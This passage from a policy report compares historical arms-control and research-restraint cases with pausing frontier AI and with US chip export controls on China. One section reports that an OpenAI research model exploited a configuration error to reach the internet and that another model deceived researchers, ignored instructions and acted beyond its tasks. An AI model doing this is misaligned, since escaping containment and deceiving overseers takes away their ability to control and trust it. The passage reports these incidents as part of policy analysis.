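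Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stocks within three months. Measures to check compliance would come afterwards, according to the US Energy Department's OSTI. The United States would have disarmed before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

Baruch also argued that a country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized an international plant on its territory, leaving other countries less time to respond. The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal to spread plants around the world would have made the agreement fairer but a breakout faster. An AI agreement that shared advanced models or data centres with the follower would involve the same trade-off.

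A better sequence probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses documents from Stalin's files to show how closely Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, managed the talks. In November 1946, after criticism that the Soviet position neglected control, Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection. Holloway sees this as an attempt to present a reasoned alternative and deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, rather than as a sign that Stalin expected an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

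American motives are disputed too. Baruch may have wanted to protect his country if the Soviet Union cheated, to keep a role for private industry, or to put his own name on someone else's plan. The historian Shane Maddock suggests he may have designed the plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union slowed its nuclear weapons program during the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Two senior American science officials had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about that time, but the Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

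### Test bans after the testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they discussed a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests it had secretly prepared, including the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but didn't resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Gan's model of a pause agreement considers restart times of no more than two months, but the Americans needed seven months to resume atmospheric tests, which mattered most to them.

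In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' borders. The treaty still allowed underground tests because the countries couldn't agree on inspections. Underground tests look like small earthquakes from a distance, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Nikita Khrushchev offered no more than three.

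This arrangement suited countries that already knew how to test underground. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, because the United States had more experience with underground testing. About two-thirds of the more than 1,000 American tests took place after the treaty. China called it a fraud by the nuclear powers, refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France also stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, which was one of its main purposes.

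By the time the comprehensive test ban was signed in 1996, the five established nuclear powers had carried out about 2,000 tests. France finished its last series that January and China in July, just before the signing. India had tested once, in 1974. It was the first country to call for a halt to testing, in 1954, but in 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that it would not sign.

India objected that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty stopped explosions but allowed the established powers to maintain and improve their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Those methods work best for a country with data from hundreds of past tests. India also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, because without one the ban would make an unequal position permanent. Critics suspected that India mainly wanted to keep its own option to test. They had some basis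 for this, because American satellites had spotted preparations at India's test site in late 1995, and Washington had pressed India to call them off. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed the same month.

A government may sincerely believe that a ban on a weapon is unfair and also want the weapon. Chinese officials could similarly call an agreement unfair if it stopped large training runs after American companies had completed theirs, particularly if those companies could keep using the finished models for research.

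### Launchers and warheads

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both superpowers' nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it was behind, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). It was building missiles quickly, and its leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had reached parity. They had nearly reached it when talks began in late 1969.

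The result was SALT I, a pair of agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. One limited missile defences. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. American negotiators could accept the smaller number because the United States could put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). According to an official American count from 1972, the missiles allowed under the agreement accounted for about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones.

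The 1972 SALT I agreement did not restrict MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that June that the agreement confined competition with the Soviet Union to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

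A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest to verify early. Satellites and radar could detect the flight tests in which the warheads separated, but once a country had tested MIRVs enough to deploy them, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. The first American test took place in August 1968. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing, but Kissinger advised against it because it would limit Nixon's options. By June the Americans had conducted seven tests with one type of missile and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

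In April 1970, each side offered a ban on terms that favoured itself. The Americans proposed to prohibit testing and deployment, with inspectors at missile sites. They had already done much of their testing, and they had good reason to think the Soviet Union would reject the inspectors. The Soviet delegation proposed to prohibit production and deployment but not testing, which would have given its scientists time to catch up. American officials later blamed the Soviet terms for the failure. Kieninger puts more of the blame on Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted to regain American superiority. Since neither side made an offer that the other could easily accept, it is unclear whether Moscow would have agreed to a stricter halt in 1969.

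The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, about four years after the United States, and added roughly 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. It had more of these missiles than the United States, and its largest could carry more warheads than the American ones. The higher launcher limit had compensated the Soviet Union for inferior technology, but it became an advantage once that technology caught up. American intelligence agencies exaggerated how large the advantage would become, but Kissinger soon sought limits on the weapons he had left out of the agreement.

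SALT I also contains a partial exception to the shift towards weapons that an agreement does not limit. Its missile defence treaty held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, and neither superpower built a nationwide defence in that time. The treaty did less to stop the weapons developed in response to missile defences. The United States had originally justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but it kept them after the treaty had made those defences too small to matter.

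### A ban without inspectors

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and asked for nothing in return. The programme was large and probably more advanced than the Soviet one, but it was easy to give up. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly have helped poorer countries. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and in 1972 the superpowers and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but included no inspections.

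The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed drugs and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

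The Soviet Union's reasons for doing this are still uncertain. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had really stopped. If that view was common, the American renunciation failed because nobody could verify it. Another explanation is that leading Soviet biologists saw a weapons programme as a way to get money for genetics, where their country had fallen far behind. If so, better inspection of American laboratories would have changed little.

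This is the clearest historical example of Amodei's fear that one side would unknowingly be the only one restraining itself. The United States was in that position for about twenty years but came to little harm, probably because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A leader that stopped developing AI would be less secure than the United States was if the follower's secret AI could defeat the leader's other defences.

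### When followers accept and leaders offer

A follower is more likely to want a freeze if it expects to fall further behind without one. Russia proposed a freeze in 1898 because Kuropatkin saw a race that it could hardly afford. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1964, but it refused a freeze because its leaders saw that they were closing the gap. Japan's pro-treaty leaders accepted a 60% ratio in 1922 because they expected the United States to outbuild them otherwise. Japan's exit in 1936 does not fit this pattern, because the United States could still outbuild it. By then, officers who cared more about status and the decisive battle had taken control of naval policy.

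Bessent's argument therefore doesn't consider whether the gap is growing or shrinking. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up soon, they have the same reason to wait that the Soviet Union had. If the restrictions on chips and distillation widen the gap instead, they might find a limit more attractive. But Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a follower is also less willing to lock in a large lead. Japan could accept its lower ratio only in exchange for something that made it safer near home.

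Leading powers usually proposed limits that would preserve their position. Hughes did so with battleships, Lyndon Johnson's government with the missile freeze and McNamara with the test ban. There are two important exceptions. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee would have given up the American monopoly, though Baruch's changes to its plan would have protected the monopoly for longer. Nixon did give up a lead in biological weapons, because he didn't need them. Neither is strong evidence that a leading power would surrender an advantage it regarded as decisive.

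States usually shifted their competition to whatever an agreement still allowed. Navies built cruisers, and the superpowers tested underground and added warheads to the launchers they were allowed to keep. The agreements still had some value, because a cruiser cost much less than a battleship and underground tests spared people from fallout. The ban on biological weapons left no legal way to compete, and the Soviet Union competed in secret. A wider ban can therefore close off legal alternatives, but it needs more verification, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that states have a reason to refuse it.

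Seven negotiations are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, especially since the same two superpowers took part in five of them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The agreements that lasted covered weapons one side could count without the other's help, such as battleships and missile silos. Large data centres are similarly hard to hide, but their capabilities are harder to measure because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, much as MIRVs let the same launchers carry more warheads. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) accepts that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, since data and algorithms would continue to improve.

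SALT I suggests two more specific problems. An agreement might allow China more chips to compensate for better American algorithms. If those algorithms then spread to China, it would keep the larger allowance without the disadvantage that had justified it. A limit may also be harder to verify once someone has trained the forbidden model, because a large training run occupies a data centre for weeks or months, whereas someone can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere. MIRVs posed a similar problem, since tests were easier to detect than warheads already deployed in silos, although missiles can't be copied as models can.

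AI also changes much faster than these weapons did. France's lead in field guns lasted about ten years, and the American leads in atomic bombs and MIRVs lasted about four. The American lead in AI is a matter of months. The SALT I talks took two and a half years. At the rate METR reported in November, AI time horizons would double eight times in that period. Governments can move faster. The Washington conference produced a treaty in about 90 days, but Hughes arrived with a complete proposal, and it dealt with ships, which everyone knew how to count.

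The notice period for leaving an agreement would have to be shorter too. A country had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty, which was reasonable when a battleship took longer than that to build. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country six months behind the leader gave notice and resumed work when the notice period ended, the others would have little time to decide how to respond.

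The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on ownership. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies develop most AI. Field guns are a closer match. By 1906, two German companies and several French ones had quick-firing guns for export. German manufacturers equipped Belgium and supplied designs to Russia, and Germany fought both countries in 1914. During a crisis over Morocco in 1905–06, Germany's war minister warned that rearming any faster would mean asking the companies to suspend their foreign orders, which other countries would notice. A government that wants to slow AI development, or to keep its lead while slowing it, would similarly depend on companies with foreign customers and their own plans.

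Inspectors might also expose companies' secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect as drug and biotechnology firms. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might reveal those firms' trade secrets and partly because American officials thought it would miss cheating anyway.

Limits on AI would also cost companies revenue and governments some of the growth they expect from it, whereas the limits on battleships and missile defences saved governments money. Kuropatkin wanted his freeze to save money too. When Japan, Britain and the United States stopped seeing naval spending as a waste in the 1930s, they lost one of their main reasons to keep the treaties. An AI agreement would lack that reason from the start, so it would have to rely more on fear of the technology or of the other side.

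## Cases in which the leader was restricted

Most of the arms agreements restricted both the stronger and the weaker side. In other cases, a rule or promise restricted the leader while some or all of its rivals could continue, which is what critics of unilateral restraint in AI fear. Economists have estimated how much the leader lost in one such case, in stem cell research.

### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

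In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Making a new line of these cells (a population that a laboratory keeps growing) meant destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on lines that already existed.

George W. Bush's restriction on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research was mild. Scientists could still create and study new stem cell lines with private or state money, though a laboratory that also took federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically apart. The federal government had never funded this research, so scientists lost only money they had expected. Bill Clinton's administration had invited grant applications in 2000, and Bush's officials stopped reviewing them. But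 mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines that federal grants could still support, which made those lines a poor basis for treatments.

Other countries were gaining on the United States in many sciences, so a simple count of American papers would not show the policy's effect. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) therefore uses RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, as a comparison, because the policy did not cover it. Like stem cell research, RNA interference had its breakthrough in 1998. American scientists pioneered it, and biologists considered it about as important as stem cell research. Its methods are so different that stem cell researchers could not easily move into it.

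They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the later papers that cited each group, inside and outside the United States. The American shortfall is then roughly

1 − (S_US/S_other)/(R_US/R_other)

where S is the growth in papers building on the stem cell work after the policy and R is the growth in papers building on RNA interference. Suppose that stem cell papers double in the United States and quadruple elsewhere, while RNA interference papers triple in the United States and quadruple elsewhere. The two ratios are 0.5 and 0.75, so the shortfall is 33%. Without the comparison field, it would look like 50%. The actual analysis also allowed for the age of each early paper and for how heavily scientists cited it.

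By this measure, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, a difference from the expected level was no longer detectable.

The policy can explain little of the 2001 figure, because a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the figure to uncertainty after the 2000 election. If they are right, American scientists held back before the policy was in place. A long public debate about limiting AI could have some of the same effect on a leading company's investors and staff, although so far the companies have kept developing AI.

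### How American researchers recovered

The rebound began in 2004, before state governments could have caused it. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005. Private donors gave money sooner, and Harvard, which set up a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million for it by 2006.

Few universities could do that. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average and then recovered almost completely, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and had only partly recovered by 2007. A restriction on a leading country can therefore change the ranking of institutions within that country more than it changes the country's own rank.

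Working with foreign partners also helped keep American scientists in the field. The number of papers by purely American teams fell the most, while the number that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and then showed no further effect. But these collaborations presumably also taught the foreign partners a good deal. An AI company under a national limit could try something similar by training its models in a friendly country, unless the limit applied to the company wherever it worked.

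In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They found that the US restrictions had no significant effect on the number of American papers. American scientists had a 34% share of the papers, the same as their share in RNA interference research.

The two results can both be true, because scientists published only 42 of those 1,847 papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early shortfall hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues themselves mention an early lag. Together the studies suggest that the United States fell behind for about three years and then caught up. Most of the field's growth came after those years. If the important discoveries had come in 2002 and 2003, the same shortfall would have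 done the United States much more harm.

### Which countries gained

Some countries allowed this research freely, while others had tighter legal restrictions than the United States. Vakili and colleagues' figures show how each group did relative to its share of RNA interference research.

| Country | Its own policy | Share of embryonic stem cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
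| United States | Limits on federal money | 34% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | Permissive | 8% | 6% |
| South Korea | Permissive | 5% | 2% |
| Israel | Permissive | 4% | 1% |
| Singapore | Permissive | 4% | 1% |
| China | Permissive | 6% | 13% |
| Germany | Restrictive | 4% | 7% |
| Japan | Restrictive | 4% | 10% |
| All permissive countries | | 54% | 37% |
| All restrictive countries | | 11% | 25% |

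Over the whole period, the permissive countries' gain matched losses by countries such as Germany and Japan rather than a loss by the United States. China was free to pursue the research but still had less than half the share that it had in RNA interference, so being unrestricted was evidently not enough. Israel already had some of the world's few experienced laboratories, and its scientists had worked with Thomson.

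The United States did lose ground in creating new cell lines, the one activity that the policy targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of that work fell by about 6% relative to the American share of the field. Permissive countries did particularly well in creating new lines between 2002 and 2005. But this work made up less than a tenth of the papers, so the American decline barely shows in the totals.

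Followers may also have tried harder because the leader was holding back. Vakili and colleagues quote a study of China, India and Brazil in which interviewees in all three countries said American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field. Gan's catch-up formula leaves out this effect, so if an American pause encouraged Beijing to invest more in AI, China would catch up sooner than the formula implies.

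Papers are only a rough measure of a lead. Neither study covers the resulting patents or treatments, where a three-year delay might have mattered more or less than it did in the journals.

### Satellites under weapons rules

In the 1990s, American companies dominated the market for commercial communications satellites, and Chinese rockets launched some of their satellites. After several of the rockets failed, the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and a congressional inquiry concluded that their advice could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving satellites onto the list of weapons that require the State Department's permission to export. The change took effect in March 1999.

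The American rule on satellite exports was meant to deny satellites to China, but it also restricted the leader. American manufacturers now needed licences to sell satellites or parts, even to allies, and to discuss technical details with foreign customers. European manufacturers advertised satellites built without American parts. Because these satellites did not need American licences, Chinese rockets could launch them, and launched several from 2005 onwards. China therefore still got satellites, and Europe won some of the business that the United States gave up.

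The amount of business American companies lost to export controls is still disputed. Industry figures differ according to what they count, but most show the American share falling from well over half in the late 1990s to half or less by the mid-2000s. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. But those companies wanted looser rules, and they could not be sure which contracts they would otherwise have won.

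Other events around the same time could also have lowered the American market share. The telecommunications crash of 2001 cut demand, European manufacturers had merged into stronger firms, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, had trouble with the solar panels on its newest model. Buyers order only a few dozen large communications satellites even in a good year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares a lot. There is also no comparison field for satellites, as RNA interference was for stem cells. The export rules probably reduced American firms' lead, but the fall in market share is more an upper limit on that effect than an estimate of it.

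Congress allowed most commercial satellites to come off the weapons list in 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China. By then European firms had spent well over a decade building their business. An American stem cell laboratory could rejoin its field as soon as it found a donor, but a satellite maker had to win back customers who had planned around a competitor's product. AI companies that sell to businesses are probably somewhere in between, since switching models is fairly easy.

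### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

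Nobody is known to have broken the pause, and no follower overtook the United States during it. But scientists in other countries stopped too, so the pause is weak evidence of what happens when a leader stops alone. The field was also small enough for its leaders to know one another, few laboratories could do the experiments, and there were no products to sell yet. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing some credit for a discovery. Even the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme was too far behind in genetics to take much advantage of the pause.

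Safety rules for genetic engineering affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. From 1976, the US National Institutes of Health allowed the researchers it funded to do some experiments only in highly secure laboratories. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, and in 1978 it had to take the work to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a young company in California, built its insulin gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently, and succeeded first that year. It might have won even without the rules.

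### Anthropic's withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the order to concerns about cybersecurity. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

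As with the satellites, an export control ended up restricting the leader at home. It stopped the use of two finished models but did not bar Anthropic from training new ones. Development may still have slowed a little, because foreign researchers at the company could not lawfully use its best tools. Foreign laboratories lost the chance to distil from the two models.

Customers who needed a comparable model during those 19 days had to look elsewhere, so American competitors may have gained some business. Any gain in relative capability would have been too small to detect. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even a complete 19-day halt would set a leader back by about 0.7 points, a difference Epoch AI would count as a tie. Moonshot's Kimi K3 sharply cut the measured American lead two weeks after the models came back, but the company is very unlikely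 to have developed it in that time.

### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for the second time in three months after one of its research models used a configuration error in September 2026 to gain limited access to the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make it six days.

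OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and then fixed the flaws they found. It also cut off internet access. OpenAI gave up less than two weeks of training to improve containment, which is what Amodei wanted the extra time for, although better containment is not the same as a slower race. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

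OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In late September, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

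Customers therefore waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade, and in the meantime they had GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. OpenAI could keep working on the next model after calling off the release, and the November launch shows that it did. By the same calculation as before, the 11-day halt in training corresponds to about 0.4 points on Epoch's index. A new DeepSeek model did narrow the gap in September, by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, but it must have been nearly finished before OpenAI paused.

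No government had required any of this. Condon reported that President Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to pause together might face antitrust claims that a company pausing alone would not. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this lowers the value of a subscription. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

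The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead the other three companies' AI work, publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite the employees' July letter. The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing individual responsibility with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by its own decision or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

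Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for a waiver.

American antitrust law does not prohibit competitors from merely behaving alike, so the plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement. They may also struggle to show that the agreement slowed anyone down. OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within about two weeks of the essay, and it paused training after an incident of its own.

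Even if the suit fails, it matters to the question of leads because companies lose the least ground when they slow down together, and the suit makes that the legally riskiest kind of restraint. If they may slow down only one at a time, the first to do so loses ground to the others. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this without a contract because each slows down in the expectation that its rival will too. But real executives create that expectation partly by saying in public what they intend to do, and the plaintiffs are treating such statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

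### Restrictions that a leader could afford

Restraint looks fairly safe in these cases, but it would probably look that way even if it were risky, because governments and companies are more willing to restrict a leader when they think little depends on the lead. Bush limited grants in a field that had few products, Berg's colleagues put off experiments they could do the following year, and OpenAI paused for days at a time. Leaders who believed they would lose everything by pausing mostly refused to pause, so they are missing from this set of cases.

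The restrictions also either left alternatives open or were short. American stem cell scientists could seek funding from private donors, and Genentech could use another method. A law that capped every training run in the country would leave fewer alternatives, so the leader might lose more than American biologists did. An 11-day pause is too short to test what Gan's model implies about a 12-month pause.

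None of these restrictions held a leader back in an open race for military power. The satellite rules came closest, but the visible losses were contracts. American biologists could fall behind for three years and then recover because nobody could use a temporary lead in stem cells to stop them. These cases don't show whether a rival could use a temporary lead in AI that way, which is the main thing Amodei and his critics need to know.

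## Cases in which the follower was denied technology

Western governments tried to hold back the Soviet bloc for more than forty years by refusing to sell it technology, and the United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members kept common lists of weapons and civilian technology that they would not sell to communist countries. Any member could veto an exception, but CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish a government that enforced the lists poorly.

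In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964. The first copies reached users in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying gave Soviet engineers a tested design and a lot of Western software, but it kept them a generation behind and drew people away from Soviet designs. CoCom's export controls were not the only cause of the delay, because Soviet factories had trouble making the copies reliably and the planned economy gave them little reason to improve.

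The Soviet Union also got around the lists. In the early 1980s a KGB officer spying for France, Vladimir Vetrov, handed over thousands of documents about a Soviet programme that assigned spies specific Western technologies to obtain. Around the same time a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

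The controls also hurt exporters. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that the American economy lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of export controls. The figure depends on guesses about which sales would have gone through without the controls. The panel wanted shorter control lists that all the allies would enforce, and the political scientist Michael Mastanduno found in *Economic Containment* (1992) that the allies cooperated best when the list was short.

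AI chips should be easier to control than machine tools were. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

### The American rules since 2022

The US export rules of October 2022 covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it legally in China for about a year. Washington then dropped the condition on data exchange speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as tightening progressively but irregularly over the whole period.

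| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for equipment to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Licences for the slowed-down chips too, and for sales to more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and on more equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights |
| April to July 2025 | A halt to sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then a reversal |
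| December 2025 | Permission to sell the much stronger H200, with 25% of the price going to the US government |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The rules score a chip by its total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, while the H20 scores less than 2,400. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Within another five months, it had approved the H200, which scores more than six times as high.

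Until this year, a Chinese company could also rent chips that it could not buy. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the guidance of 31 May covered sales to any company with a Chinese parent, and that officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap to close. Renting was still possible after that guidance. The November rule addresses this by requiring a licence for chips going into any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

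"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is low. The rule also counts linked data centres as one, as Morrison Foerster explain, and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to get a licence. Exporters now need licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that someone will send the chips on (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

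The same rule formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. Amodei wanted tighter controls on weights, so removing this one went against his plan.

### Chips that China may buy but mostly doesn't

Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which draws on a release by the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

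In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing began admitting H200s case by case in August, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

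Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it would be permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). It has left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

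In December 2026, the American and Chinese governments are both limiting China's supply of American chips. Washington withholds the best ones, and Beijing has been turning away most of the second-best. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing is doing this because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

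### Estimates of the compute gap

Published estimates of the gap differ by a factor of about 80, mostly because they compare different things.

| Source | What it compares | Method | Ratio, US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | AI supercomputers in each country | Share of known capacity | 5 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Compute available if Washington tightens its controls | Another group's forecast | 11 to 1 |
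| Anthropic | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | The companies' product plans | 25 to 1 |
| Chhabra | Quality and number of chips made in 2025 | Testimony by US officials | 400 to 1 |

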